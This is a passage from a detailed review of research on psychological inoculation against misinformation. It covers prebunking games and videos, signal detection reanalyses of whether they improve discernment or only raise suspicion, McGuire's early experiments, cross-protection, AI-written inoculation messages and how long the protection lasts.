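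People also knew from the question to look for a technique. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* that people who can identify a technique when asked may not notice it unprompted while scrolling.

### Six more videos

Biddlestone and colleagues used almost the same method to test six new videos in Britain. The first three, which they tested on 1,583 people, dealt with polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts. The fake experts video introduces Dr Trusmi, who has a "GhD in cashology" from the University of Multilevel Marketing. The polarisation video tells a mock news story about a pineapple pizza lover caught in immoral acts, then explains how a manipulator can search the internet for rare cases like this and present them as typical of a whole group.

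Each participant rated 12 posts covering all three tactics. People who had watched a video about one tactic rated posts using that tactic as more manipulative than the control group did. The effects were 0.41 for polarisation, 0.30 for conspiracy theories and 0.21 for fake experts.

The results for discernment were weaker. Only the polarisation video produced a statistically significant improvement on its own tactic (*d* = 0.20). The effect was 0.17 for conspiracy theories and 0.02 for fake experts. In an exploratory analysis that allowed for differences between individual posts, each video produced a small improvement, but it was only just significant for conspiracy theories and fake experts.

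People who watched the fake experts video were no better than the control group at telling posts with fake experts from sound ones, but people who watched the *polarisation* video were better at it (*d* = 0.22). We would not expect this if each video taught people to recognise one pattern. The polarisation video may have made people read more carefully in general. Fake experts may also be hard to recognise from the text of a post, however good the lesson. The video tells viewers to check an expert's credentials and evidence, and they could not do much of that while rating a short post.

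The other three videos, tested on 1,603 people, taught logical fallacies. *Whataboutism* deflects a criticism by accusing someone else of similar behaviour. *Moving the goalposts* means changing what would count as evidence after someone has met the original demand. A *straw man* is a distorted version of an opponent's argument that is easier to refute. All three videos made people more likely to detect the fallacy, but only the one on straw men improved discernment. The video on moving the goalposts seemed to make people distrust the relevant posts whether or not they contained the fallacy.

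Together, the two sets of experiments support the claim that a 90-second video can teach people to notice a named technique in a post they have not seen before, at least for a few minutes. The effect depends a good deal on the technique. In the 2022 experiments, the effect on recognition was largest for false dichotomies, perhaps because the whole pattern is visible in a single sentence. To recognise a straw man or moved goalposts in ordinary life, a reader has to know what the opponent really said or what evidence someone first asked for.

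### Watching, playing and practising

Designers who want to teach people to recognise a technique have to choose between a passive form, such as a video, and an active one, such as the game *Bad News*. Generalising from the research so far, Harjani and colleagues say that longer and more involving treatments broadly have larger and longer-lasting effects. Biddlestone and colleagues say that a game may help people absorb the tactics more thoroughly, but only if they are motivated enough to finish and understand it, whereas a video can reach people who would never have looked for a lesson.

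McGuire found that reading refutations worked better than writing them, apparently because his students had too little material to write their own. A chatbot might get round this by asking people for their own arguments and helping when they run out.

*Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested inoculation through conversation with a chatbot called Forty, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Forty appeared to disagree with a true statement, then led the participant through a set of misconceptions and encouraged them to disprove each one. The experiment covered specific issues, such as binge drinking and dental hygiene, so it can inform how people should practise but doesn't show whether they can learn to recognise manipulation techniques in general.

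Each of the 61 participants completed four lessons: one with the chatbot, one writing refutations of four misconceptions, one reading a supportive essay and one with no treatment. In every lesson, they went straight on to read an attack message and rated their certainty about the true statement on McGuire's 15-point scale.

The attack reduced certainty by 0.5 points after the chatbot, 1.62 after writing, 1.8 after reading and 2.18 after no treatment. The chatbot's result differed statistically significantly from no treatment, but not from writing or reading. When Szabó and colleagues adjusted for how far each person's certainty had fallen without treatment, the chatbot did protect certainty better than both writing and reading.

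Other analyses in the same paper give much less reason for confidence. Tests that compared all the conditions at once showed no significant differences in how people responded to the attack. Certainty also fell much more on some topics than on others, and no treatment had a significant benefit in a model that accounted for topics and individuals. In that model, the chatbot's estimated advantage over no treatment was 0.32 points (standard error 0.38). People lost less certainty from the start of the lesson to the end after reading the essay (0.54 points) than after talking to the chatbot (1.35), but this difference was not significant either.

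The experiment also lacked the comparison that would best answer McGuire's question, because people in the reading condition read a supportive essay rather than a refutation. If the chatbot does work better, that could be because people practised arguing, or because they encountered the misconceptions and learned what was wrong with them, which they would also have done by reading a refutation.

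## Does prebunking make people better judges, or only more suspicious?

After playing *Bad News* or watching one of the videos, people rated manipulative posts worse. This could reflect better discernment or only response bias. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to separate the two explanations using signal detection theory, but have reached opposite conclusions.

### Signal detection theory

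The theory grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip on the screen was an aircraft or static. An operator who reported every faint blip would miss few aircraft but raise many false alarms. The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the same trade-off applies to any judgement of this kind.

Applied to social media, the theory assumes that each post gives a reader some impression of how manipulative it is. These impressions vary, but manipulative posts seem more manipulative on average than sound ones. The reader calls a post manipulative when the impression is above a certain threshold. The reader's skill depends on how different the two kinds of post seem, and a lower threshold makes the reader more suspicious.

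Researchers estimate both from two proportions. *H* is the share of manipulative items that people call manipulative, and *F* is the share of sound items that they call manipulative. The formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its average, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84 per cent lies below the point one standard deviation above the average, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

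The first measure, *d′* ("d-prime"), is discernment, the number of standard deviations between the average impressions of the two kinds of posts. The second, *c*, is response bias. It is zero when the threshold lies halfway between the two averages, and negative when people call posts manipulative on weaker evidence.

Suppose that before training, people label 69 per cent of manipulative posts and 31 per cent of sound posts as manipulative. The table compares this starting point with two groups after training, one that has only become more suspicious and one that has become better at judging. The last column assumes equal numbers of manipulative and sound posts.

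| Group | H | F | d′ | c | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0 | 69% |
| More suspicious | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.99 | −0.50 | 67% |
| Better at judging | 0.77 | 0.23 | 1.48 | 0 | 77% |

For the suspicious group, z(0.84) is 0.99 and z(0.50) is 0, so *d′* is 0.99, the same as before training. They catch more manipulative posts only because they now call more posts of both kinds manipulative, including half of the sound ones. But in a study that tested only manipulative posts, they would score higher than the better judges, with 84 per cent right against 77 per cent.

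Testing sound posts too does not completely solve the problem. The 2022 video experiments and many other studies measure discernment by the gap between average ratings of manipulative and sound posts, but this gap can change when only response bias has changed. If people start by calling 31 per cent of manipulative posts and 7 per cent of sound posts manipulative, and later call 69 and 31 per cent manipulative, the gap grows from 24 to 38 percentage points, even though *d′*, which measures the ability to tell the two kinds of post apart, is about 1 both times.

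### The reanalysis of the games

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) applied the theory to data from 17,867 people in five published papers. Four of the papers tested *Bad News*, and the fifth tested *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation from the same research group.

Participants had rated headlines on seven-point scales, so Modirrousta-Galian and Higham treated each point as a possible threshold. They calculated the two proportions at every threshold and plotted one against the other to get a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. The area under this curve measures discernment without assuming that impressions follow a bell curve. It equals 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. Under the simpler theory, the *d′* values of 0.99 and 1.48 in the example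 correspond to areas of about 0.76 and 0.85.

They measured response bias with an index that runs from −1 to 1, where positive values mean that people tend to rate items as false. If *t* is the share of true items that people call true and *f* is the share of false items that they call true, the index is:

[(1 − t)(1 − f) − tf] / [(1 − t)(1 − f) + tf]

The suspicious group in the example would score 0.68, and the other two groups would score 0.

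In the randomised trial of *Bad News* by Basol and colleagues, participants also rated three true headlines, but the published paper left out those ratings. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham included them in their reanalysis. Among *Bad News* players, the area under the curve, which measures how well people distinguish true headlines from fake ones, went from 0.73 before the game to 0.75 after it, which was not a statistically significant change. Response bias, here the tendency to rate headlines as unreliable whether or not they are true, rose from 0.07 to 0.24. Neither measure changed significantly among people who played *Tetris* instead. After playing *Bad News*, people rated both fake and true headlines as less reliable.

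In the first *Bad News* study, from 2019, discernment improved slightly, from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the choice of headlines. The two true items reported that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union. Players already rated these at 6.10 out of 7 on average, and a game was unlikely to make them doubt such familiar facts. The false items, such as one about a delay to the television series *Game of Thrones*, were invented and much less certain, so their ratings had more room to change.

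In the pooled results, discernment improved from pre-test to post-test by a *d* of 0.17 among people who played the game and 0.09 among controls, but the difference of 0.08 was not statistically significant. Response bias rose by 0.57 among players and 0.16 among controls, and this difference was significant.

The evidence that the games made people more suspicious is stronger than the evidence that they failed to improve discernment. The reported figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 for the difference in discernment, so the games may not have changed discernment at all, or may have improved it as much as supporters of prebunking report elsewhere. Several experiments also used only two or three true headlines, which is too few to represent true news.

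### Later tests of *Bad News*

The main exception was a study by Iyengar and colleagues, who tested *Bad News* on 1,002 Indian adults. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data, they found that discernment had improved by a *d* of 0.45. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so discernment may have improved only because the second set was easier.

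Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, tested this possibility with 150 Indian participants and the same headlines. Half saw the headline sets in the original order and half in reverse. Neither discernment (*d* = 0.04) nor response bias (*d* = 0.10) changed significantly. They would very probably have detected an effect as large as 0.45, but they planned the sample to detect effects of 0.30 or more, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

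Seabrooke and colleagues also list 14 experiments on *Bad News* that researchers have analysed with ROC curves. In six of them, discernment improved significantly in at least one group. Apart from the Indian study, these improvements ranged from 0.06 to 0.19. Most of the experiments had no control group, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

The list includes the two experiments that used misinformation taken from social media. In the larger one, with 1,216 players, discernment improved by only 0.02 while response bias rose by 0.37, so the increased resistance to real misinformation that Roozenbeek and colleagues reported was mostly greater suspicion.

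In another experiment, one group played *Bad News* and then did exercises that gave them feedback on their answers. Their discernment improved by 0.06, while people who only played the game did not improve. The effect is tiny, but feedback could plausibly reduce indiscriminate suspicion, because people find out when they have wrongly rejected something true.

### What the added suspicion could mean

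Response bias can rise for two reasons, and signal detection measures cannot show which one applies. People may see as much evidence in a post as before but require more to call it reliable, or they may keep the same threshold but see every post as less reliable.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suggest that the experiments themselves could have caused the increase in suspicion. Many of the tests contained far more false headlines than true ones. Participants could have noticed this during the first test and started the second with a stricter threshold for judging a headline true. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* also raises the possibility that the suspicion comes from the studies' design.

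Unequal numbers of true and false headlines cannot fully explain the increased suspicion. The *Go Viral!* study used equal numbers, and players still became more suspicious. *Tetris* players also saw the unequal mixtures, but their response bias rose much less.

The second change could happen even if the games teach exactly what they are supposed to. Reputable news outlets also use emotional language and emphasise conflict, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite research that found highly polarised coverage of COVID-19 in well-known American newspapers. A player who has learned to notice polarising language will notice it there too, and may wrongly conclude that the story is false.

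### The larger meta-analyses

The next analyses covered many more treatments than the two games. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants. In the version corrected in 2025, inoculation made false items seem less credible (*d* = 0.36) and true items seem more credible (*d* = 0.20). It also improved discernment in the 12 studies that measured it (*d* = 0.20).

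True items became more credible after inoculation, whereas they should have become less credible if it only made people suspicious. But the increase came almost entirely from issue-based treatments, which raised the credibility of true items by 0.40, compared with 0.04 for technique-based ones. It was largest for climate change, at 0.57. An issue-based message often includes evidence for the true claim, such as how many climate scientists agree, so it is not surprising that people believe the claim more afterwards. A lesson about manipulation techniques does not provide such evidence.

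Lu and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published. When they corrected for it, the effect on false items fell from 0.36 to 0.14 and was no longer statistically significant. They found no sign of publication bias for discernment, but they measured discernment as a gap between ratings, which can change with response bias alone.

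Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between studies by van der Linden's team and studies by other researchers, which they find somewhat reassuring. But they compared ratings of true items and ratings of false items, not discernment. At least four of the five papers behind the discernment result came from van der Linden and collaborators, so that result has little independent support.

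*Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* covers 85,373 people in 40 studies. Inoculation made people find misleading content less credible (*d* = 0.35) and made them less willing to share it (*d* = 0.23). But the analysis did not include true content, so these results could also mean that people became more suspicious of everything.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) responded to criticism of the games in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved discernment without increasing response bias. The team included van der Linden and Lewandowsky, who helped develop several of the treatments.

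They used a hierarchical Bayesian model to estimate the effects in all the experiments together. Vuorre (2017), in *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package*, shows how to write signal detection theory as a regression in which a treatment can change discernment and response bias separately. A hierarchical version can draw on the whole data set when a participant has rated only a few items. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham instead calculated a separate area under the curve for each participant, which gives noisy results with only two or three true headlines.

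Stafford finds this evidence fairly persuasive, and notes that Simchon and colleagues preregistered the analysis and published their data and code. But all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the group's test items tend to have clearer signs of manipulation than real posts, people could get better at judging those items without getting much better at judging real ones. More experiments with the same flaw would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

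Another large analysis, posted in 2025, came to the opposite conclusion. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* is a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once, partly through shared control groups. It used individual data from 30,530 participants in 30 experiments. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to judge information false, but did not improve their discernment. Paying people for correct answers did improve it, without making them more suspicious.

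This analysis includes far fewer inoculated people than its size suggests. According to its supplement, only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis had received inoculation alone. The extended analysis included 2,711 such people, and another 1,466 who had received inoculation with feedback. Far more people in the extended analysis, 7,894, had received media literacy training.

The researchers also converted rating scales into categories such as true and false, treated midpoint answers as missing, and excluded participants with missing values. In all, they lost 27.68 per cent of participants. People who choose the midpoint are unsure, and training may be most likely to change their judgement.

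### Why the results conflict

The table compares the three analyses that used signal detection theory.

| Analysis | Treatments | People | How it measured discernment | Discernment | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Two games | 17,867 | Area under the curve for each person | No reliable gain over controls | More suspicious |
| Simchon and colleagues | Games and videos from one research group | 37,025 | Hierarchical Bayesian model | Better | No increase |
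| Network meta-analysis | Many kinds, with few people inoculated | 30,530 | Ratings reduced to categories | No gain from inoculation | More suspicious |

The results on discernment may conflict less than they seem to. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small improvement, and Simchon and colleagues had more data and a model better suited to detecting one. The network meta-analysis included few inoculated people and discarded some of the information in their ratings. A true effect of 0.1 or 0.2 could have produced all three results.

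The test items also differed. The 2022 video experiments used matched manipulative and neutral posts, so participants were looking for the feature the video had taught. In most of the game experiments, participants compared invented false headlines with true news, which could also contain manipulative techniques. Training in these techniques should help more with the matched posts, so an analysis that includes many videos should find more improvement than one restricted to games.

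The conflict over response bias is harder to explain. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found a large, statistically significant increase in suspicion after the games, and Graham and colleagues found the same when they applied signal detection theory to their replications. Simchon and colleagues, however, found no increase for games or videos. Unequal numbers of true and false headlines could explain some of the difference, but *Go Viral!* had equal numbers. To settle the question, independent researchers would need to test the games on large, balanced sets of real posts.

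So far, there is reasonable evidence that prebunking videos make people slightly better at recognising manipulative posts. The evidence that games do this is weaker, and games seem more likely than videos to increase suspicion.

### Manipulative or false

*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook et al., 2024) separates two judgements that much of this research combines. To distinguish judging whether a headline is true from judging whether it is manipulative, the study used both true and false headlines and varied whether each was emotionally manipulative or neutral.

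A video about emotional manipulation helped participants recognise emotionally manipulative headlines, but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. They judged accuracy better only when the researchers combined the video with an accuracy prompt, a message that draws attention to whether content is true. The combination worked mainly by increasing belief in true headlines.

Recognising manipulation helps people spot falsehoods only to the extent that false posts are more manipulative than true ones. If both are equally manipulative, even someone who spots manipulation perfectly would be no better at spotting falsehoods. Someone who treats manipulation as proof of falsehood would also reject true posts that are written manipulatively.

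The accuracy prompt may help by reminding people that these are separate questions. The network meta-analysis found that accuracy prompts on their own changed neither discernment nor response bias, so the prompt probably did not produce the improvement alone. People also judged better when researchers paid them for correct answers, which suggests that some errors come from lack of effort rather than lack of skill. A lesson about techniques would not fix those errors.

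### The cost of suspicion

Hoes and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found that fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation reduced belief in true content as well as false content. Stafford presents this as independent evidence against inoculation, but none of these measures is inoculation in McGuire's sense. The study does show that hearing a lot about falsehood can make people more suspicious of true content, which is a reason to test prebunking for the same effect.

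Most people may already be a little too suspicious. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, summarised 303 results from 67 papers, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the 303 results, usually by a wide margin. But in 203 of them, people made more errors on true news than on false news. Pfänder and Altay conclude that it is still unclear whether interventions against misinformation improve judgement or only add to this scepticism.

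The harm also depends on how common manipulative posts are. Laboratory tests often contain at least as many false items as true ones, but Seabrooke and colleagues note that most people see more true news than false in everyday life. Suppose 5 of every 100 posts in somebody's feed are manipulative. If this person changes like the suspicious group in the worked example, then per 100 posts they will on average catch less than one more manipulative post and wrongly reject 18 more sound ones. If they improve like the better judges, they will catch slightly less than half a manipulative post more and wrongly reject about 8 fewer sound ones.

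Whether greater suspicion is worthwhile depends on how the harm of rejecting true claims compares with the harm of believing false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting good evidence for COVID-19 vaccines does more harm than believing that 5G masts cause the disease, because people who reject the evidence may go unvaccinated. But it is sensible to be quick to suspect a message that asks for bank details, because ignoring a genuine one does little harm if the recipient checks with the bank.

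Prebunking need not make people suspicious of everything. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested an accuracy-focused inoculation by asking participants to judge true and false statements that either supported climate action or argued for delaying it. Inoculated participants were slightly better at judging false statements in favour of delay (*d* = 0.11), and their judgements of the other three kinds of statement did not change meaningfully. If they had simply become suspicious of arguments for delay, they should have made more mistakes on the true ones. The analysis was exploratory and the improvement was small, but the pattern is consistent with better judgement.

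## Does the protection reach arguments that were never taught?

McGuire designed the 1961 experiment with the messages about medical check-ups partly to test whether a defence helps against objections it does not cover. For each of four health truisms, he wrote defences and attacks around two pairs of objections, so a student who had read the answers to one pair could face an attack based on the same pair or the other one.

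The 168 students were taking introductory psychology at the University of Illinois, and each attended one two-hour session. McGuire told them he was developing a test of analytical thinking for selecting senior government staff. They had five minutes for each message, with no delay between the defence and the attack.

Without an attack, belief averaged 12.44 out of 15. The table shows average belief after an attack, for students who read any defence first. Students who had no defence or only a supportive one had not seen any objections refuted, so every objection was new to them.

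| Defence | Attack reuses refuted objections | Attack uses new objections |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive only | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supportive and refutational | 11.51 | 11.25 |

The refutational defence prevented almost 90 per cent of the fall in belief when the attack reused the refuted objections and almost none of it when the objections were new. The result was similar when students read the defence after the attack, with belief averaging 12.31 for the refuted objections and 9.62 for new ones.

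Protection could extend to refuted objections in new words, to new arguments, or to manipulation techniques that people have not learned about. The average of 12.16 is evidence that it extends to new wording, since the attack supported the refuted objections with "facts" the students had not seen. The average of 9.96 suggests that, at least within a few minutes, protection does not extend to new arguments.

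Supportive reasons helped to fill this gap. They gave no reliable protection on their own, but adding them to a refutational defence raised belief after an attack with new objections from 9.96 to 11.25. McGuire proposed that the refutations made students realise their belief was vulnerable, and the supportive message then gave them something to defend it with. Reading twice as much probably doesn't explain the gain on its own, because adding the supportive message did not help against objections that the defence had already answered.

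The content of the messages may explain part of it. One supportive reason for yearly check-ups was that they reduce unnecessary anxiety about health, and one of the objections was that they promote hypochondria. Students who had read the supportive reason already had most of a reply to this supposedly new objection. But such overlaps were not enough by themselves, because students who read only the supportive message ended at 10.54.

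Some of the averages are imprecise because the smallest groups had only 24 people. For example, students who read a refutational defence and no attack averaged 11.30, while those who also read an attack on the refuted points averaged 12.16. An attack should not strengthen a belief, so this difference is probably due to chance. The gap between refuted and new objections is much more reliable, because it was large and appeared whether the defence came first or second.

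### The delay hypothesis

In an earlier experiment, *The Generality of Immunity to Persuasion Produced by Pre-exposure to Weakened Counterarguments* (1961), Papageorgis and McGuire found instead that refuting some objections to a belief also helped protect it against others. The attack came a week after the defence. Vinson reports that the attack alone reduced belief from 13.23 to 5.73, but students who had first read refutations of different objections ended at 8.70, so the defence prevented about 40 per cent of the fall. Their belief was not significantly lower than that of students who had read refutations of the same objections the attack used.

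Another early experiment, with a gap of two days, also found protection against new objections. McGuire proposed that the delay explained the difference. A refutational defence motivates people to look for reasons to support their belief, but people who have never had to defend a truism are slow to find any. Protection against new objections should therefore grow for a while after the defence, then fade as people lose the motivation to look. This would also explain why a supportive message helped when the attack came at once, since students then had reasons ready.

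He tested the hypothesis in 1962 by varying the delay. According to Vinson, protection against new objections rose and then fell, as predicted, and was significantly stronger after two days than immediately after the defence. Protection against the refuted objections only declined.

This supports the hypothesis fairly well for truisms, but the evidence on other beliefs is less favourable. When Pryor and Steinfatt tested beliefs on which students were close to neutral, refuting objections other than those in the attack gave protection immediately but not a week later. This may be because people who have already heard both sides don't need time to find arguments, so their protection can only fade. Banas and Rains's meta-analysis found no rise in protection over time and no significant difference between attacks that used refuted objections and attacks that used new ones. *Psychological inoculation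 against problematic social media use among adolescents* describes the findings on this difference as mixed.

It is also unclear whether students spent the delay collecting arguments. In the one-week experiment, reading a refutational defence did not reliably lead them to write more arguments against the attack. Vinson reports that refutations of different objections reduced the attack's credibility about as much as refutations of the objections it used. After seeing two bad objections to the belief, students may have concluded that other objections were probably bad too.

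If that were the whole explanation, protection should have appeared within minutes, and in the check-up experiment it did not. But in a 1964 experiment without a delay, defences against objections different from those in the attack reduced its effect by about 30 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for defences against the same objections. So immediate protection against new arguments seems weak, though perhaps not always absent.

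Reading a refutation protected students better than writing one when they already knew the objections, but Vinson reports that writing worked better when the objections were new. McGuire's explanation was that students who had to write were not given good answers, and so were more motivated to look for their own.

### Protection for related beliefs

A message about one belief might also protect a related belief it never mentions. Researchers call this *cross-protection*, or umbrella protection. In an experiment with 120 young adults, a message that prepared them for pressure to have unprotected sex also helped them resist pressure to binge drink.

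Participants who disapproved of one of these two behaviours already tended to disapprove of the other (the correlation was about 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Strengthening one attitude could therefore have strengthened the other without making anyone better at answering arguments about drinking.

Parker, Rains and Ivanov (2016), in *Examining the “Blanket of Protection” Conferred by Inoculation*, randomly assigned 118 people to read an inoculation message on one topic or to a control group, then attacked their attitudes on three related topics. On two of the three, inoculated people changed their attitudes less than the control group did. They also felt more threat and argued back more, and arguing back seemed to account for most of the protection.

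That fits McGuire's theory better than the idea that one attitude strengthens another. However, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the people who argued back may have been harder to persuade anyway. Also, with two groups of about 59, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only effects of roughly *d* = 0.5 or larger, which is more than inoculation usually achieves on the topic it directly addresses. The failure on one topic is therefore weak evidence that protection did not spread there, and two successes with so few people may overstate the effect.

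### A new message for each rumour

Campaigners could also deal with new arguments by writing a new message for each one, if they could write quickly enough. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, therefore used a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write inoculation messages against rumours about American elections.

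The researchers gave the model an article from the right-wing website Breitbart promoting a rumour, along with facts from the federal government's cybersecurity agency, and asked it to write an inoculation article. They revised their instructions on one rumour, about widespread voter fraud, until experienced reviewers had no more corrections. They then reused the instructions for four more rumours, about fraudulent voter rolls, hacking, faulty voting machines and suspicious changes in vote totals after election day.

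In August 2024, 4,293 registered voters read one of these messages or an unrelated article about remote work. Everyone then read a Breitbart article promoting the rumour. On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 in the control group, but went from 4.85 to 4.78 among inoculated people (*d* = 0.23 for the difference between the groups).

The results varied by rumour. The article on voter rolls was the most persuasive, raising belief by 1.01 points in the control group but by only 0.05 points among inoculated people. The article on changing vote totals did not persuade the control group at all, so there was nothing for the inoculation to prevent.

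Linegar and colleagues call their method generalisable, and their instructions did work for rumours other than the one used to develop them. But this is different from readers becoming resistant to arguments they have not seen. The model was given the Breitbart article when it wrote each message, so readers only had to recognise claims the message had already answered. Someone still has to find a rumour and give the model an example of it before the method can help.

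They also found no evidence that messages written with human help worked better than those the model wrote alone. This comparison is weak because only the voter fraud message had gone through human review. Differences between that rumour and the other four could have hidden any benefit from the review, and each rumour had only about a fifth of the participants.

The experiment provides limited evidence on whether protection spreads to broader beliefs. Participants also rated their confidence that votes across the country would be counted accurately. Their confidence fell from 6.62 to 6.25 in the control group and from 6.69 to 6.52 in the inoculated group. After adjusting for differences between participants, inoculation raised confidence by 0.19 points relative to the control group. A week later this effect was no longer statistically significant, but the effect on the rumour itself still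 was.

Linegar and colleagues suggest that facts can counter a particular rumour without changing a deeper distrust of elections. They cite a 2024 study by Carey and colleagues in which fact-checks written by people also did not durably raise confidence in how elections are run. Linegar and colleagues had also predicted that inoculated people would believe the other election rumours less. This would have directly tested protection against new arguments, but they left the result out of the main article for lack of space.

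### The same technique on a new topic

The 2022 video experiments are the best evidence that a lesson about a technique carries over to new topics. Within minutes, all five videos helped people recognise the technique in posts on subjects the videos had not covered, whereas McGuire's refutations gave little or no immediate protection against new arguments. The two results are not directly comparable, because McGuire measured whether people kept a belief after an attack, while the video experiments mainly measured whether people noticed a technique.

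It is less clear whether the skill carries over from researchers' test items to real posts. Biddlestone and colleagues, for example, wrote their manipulative posts as clear instances of each tactic. Real posts may use a tactic less obviously or combine several. When researchers tested the game *Bad News* on misinformation that had gone viral, players mostly became more suspicious rather than better at judging. Videos might do better than the game, but this result is a reason not to assume that success on invented posts will carry over to real ones.

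### Techniques that people were not taught

Most video experiments cannot show whether learning about one technique helps with another, because participants rate only posts that use the technique in their video. Biddlestone and colleagues could test this with their videos on polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts, because every participant rated posts of all three kinds.

The table shows how each video affected judgements of the two tactics it did not teach. The numbers are effect sizes (*d*) compared with the control group, and a dash means no statistically significant difference. In the third and fourth columns, a positive number means viewers rated the posts as more manipulative.

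| Video | Untaught tactic | Manipulative posts | Sound posts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | Conspiracy theories | 0.27 | 0.21 | – |
| Polarisation | Fake experts | 0.30 | – | 0.22 |
| Conspiracy theories | Polarisation | – | – | – |
| Conspiracy theories | Fake experts | 0.26 | – | – |
| Fake experts | Polarisation | – | 0.28 | – |
| Fake experts | Conspiracy theories | – | 0.22 | – |

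Biddlestone and colleagues define cross-protection broadly, as better detection of other tactics. By that standard, it occurred in three of the six cases, but discernment improved in only one. The polarisation video made people more suspicious of both manipulative and sound posts about conspiracy theories. The fake experts video made people more suspicious of sound posts in the other two categories without helping them detect the manipulative ones.

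The one improvement in discernment could be chance. Its *p*-value was 0.031, which is not very strong evidence when there were six comparisons. In an exploratory analysis of all the posts together, the polarisation and conspiracy theory videos each improved discernment by 0.12 points on the seven-point scale. These averages include the tactic each video taught, so they don't show how much viewers improved on the other tactics.

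If the polarisation video does help more widely, its closing advice may be part of the reason. Viewers learn to be wary when a post makes them feel upset or outraged at a particular group, and they can apply this to many kinds of post, including conspiracy theories that blame a group. How this would help anyone spot a fake expert is less clear, yet that was the only untaught tactic on which viewers' discernment improved.

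## How long does the protection last?

Most of the experiments on games and videos tested people within minutes of the treatment, and the YouTube experiment tested them within a day. A campaign that runs before an election needs the effect to last for weeks.

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments on how quickly protection fades. The experiments tested a text, a game and a video, with 11,759 Americans in total.

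### Five experiments over a month

The first experiment, with 1,825 people, used a text that warned readers about misleading petitions and told them how strongly climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Readers saw such a petition immediately afterwards, about 8 days later or about 29 days later, and estimated the percentage of scientists who agree. Without the text, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84.3 to 79.5 per cent. Among people who had just read the text, the average rose from 84.7 to 92.1 per cent despite the petition.

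In the second experiment, 674 people played *Bad News* or were in a control group, and rated how reliable they found misleading posts. The last three experiments used the video on emotional language, mostly in a 30-second version, and measured how well people could tell manipulative posts from neutral ones.

The table gives effect sizes (*d*) compared with untreated people. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant. The video results come from the fifth experiment, which had 2,220 people in its final sample.

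| Treatment | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24* | no significant effect |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | not measured | 0.23 |

The text lost about half of its effect in the first eight days and much less over the next three weeks. Maertens and colleagues compare this to the forgetting curve in memory research, where people forget fastest at first. The effect was still significant after 29 days, although they had expected it to be gone by then. A Bayesian analysis gave only weak evidence for it.

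The text had already told readers what the researchers then asked them about, as the message about scientific agreement did in Cook and colleagues' experiment. Some of the lasting effect may therefore come from readers remembering a number.

The game's effect clearly faded, but whether it faded faster than the text's is less certain. So many people dropped out that the groups averaged 135 instead of the planned 220. After nine days, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the game's effect ran from about 0 to 0.5, which includes the text's effect of 0.38. Participants also rated only misleading posts, so some of what faded may have been general suspicion.

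Maertens and colleagues conclude that texts and videos can work for a month, while the effects of games seem to fade sooner. The video's month-long result depends on the study design, because everyone in the fifth experiment rated posts straight after the first video as well as a month later. The researchers count that immediate test as a kind of booster, and they report that without a booster the video's effect lost statistical significance within two weeks.

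### When the test is part of the treatment

Someone who watches a video about emotional language and then rates ten posts practises the lesson ten times. Psychologists call the resulting improvement in memory the *testing effect*. An experiment that tests everyone right after the video and again later measures the lasting effect of the video plus practice, but most people who see a prebunking advertisement get only the video.

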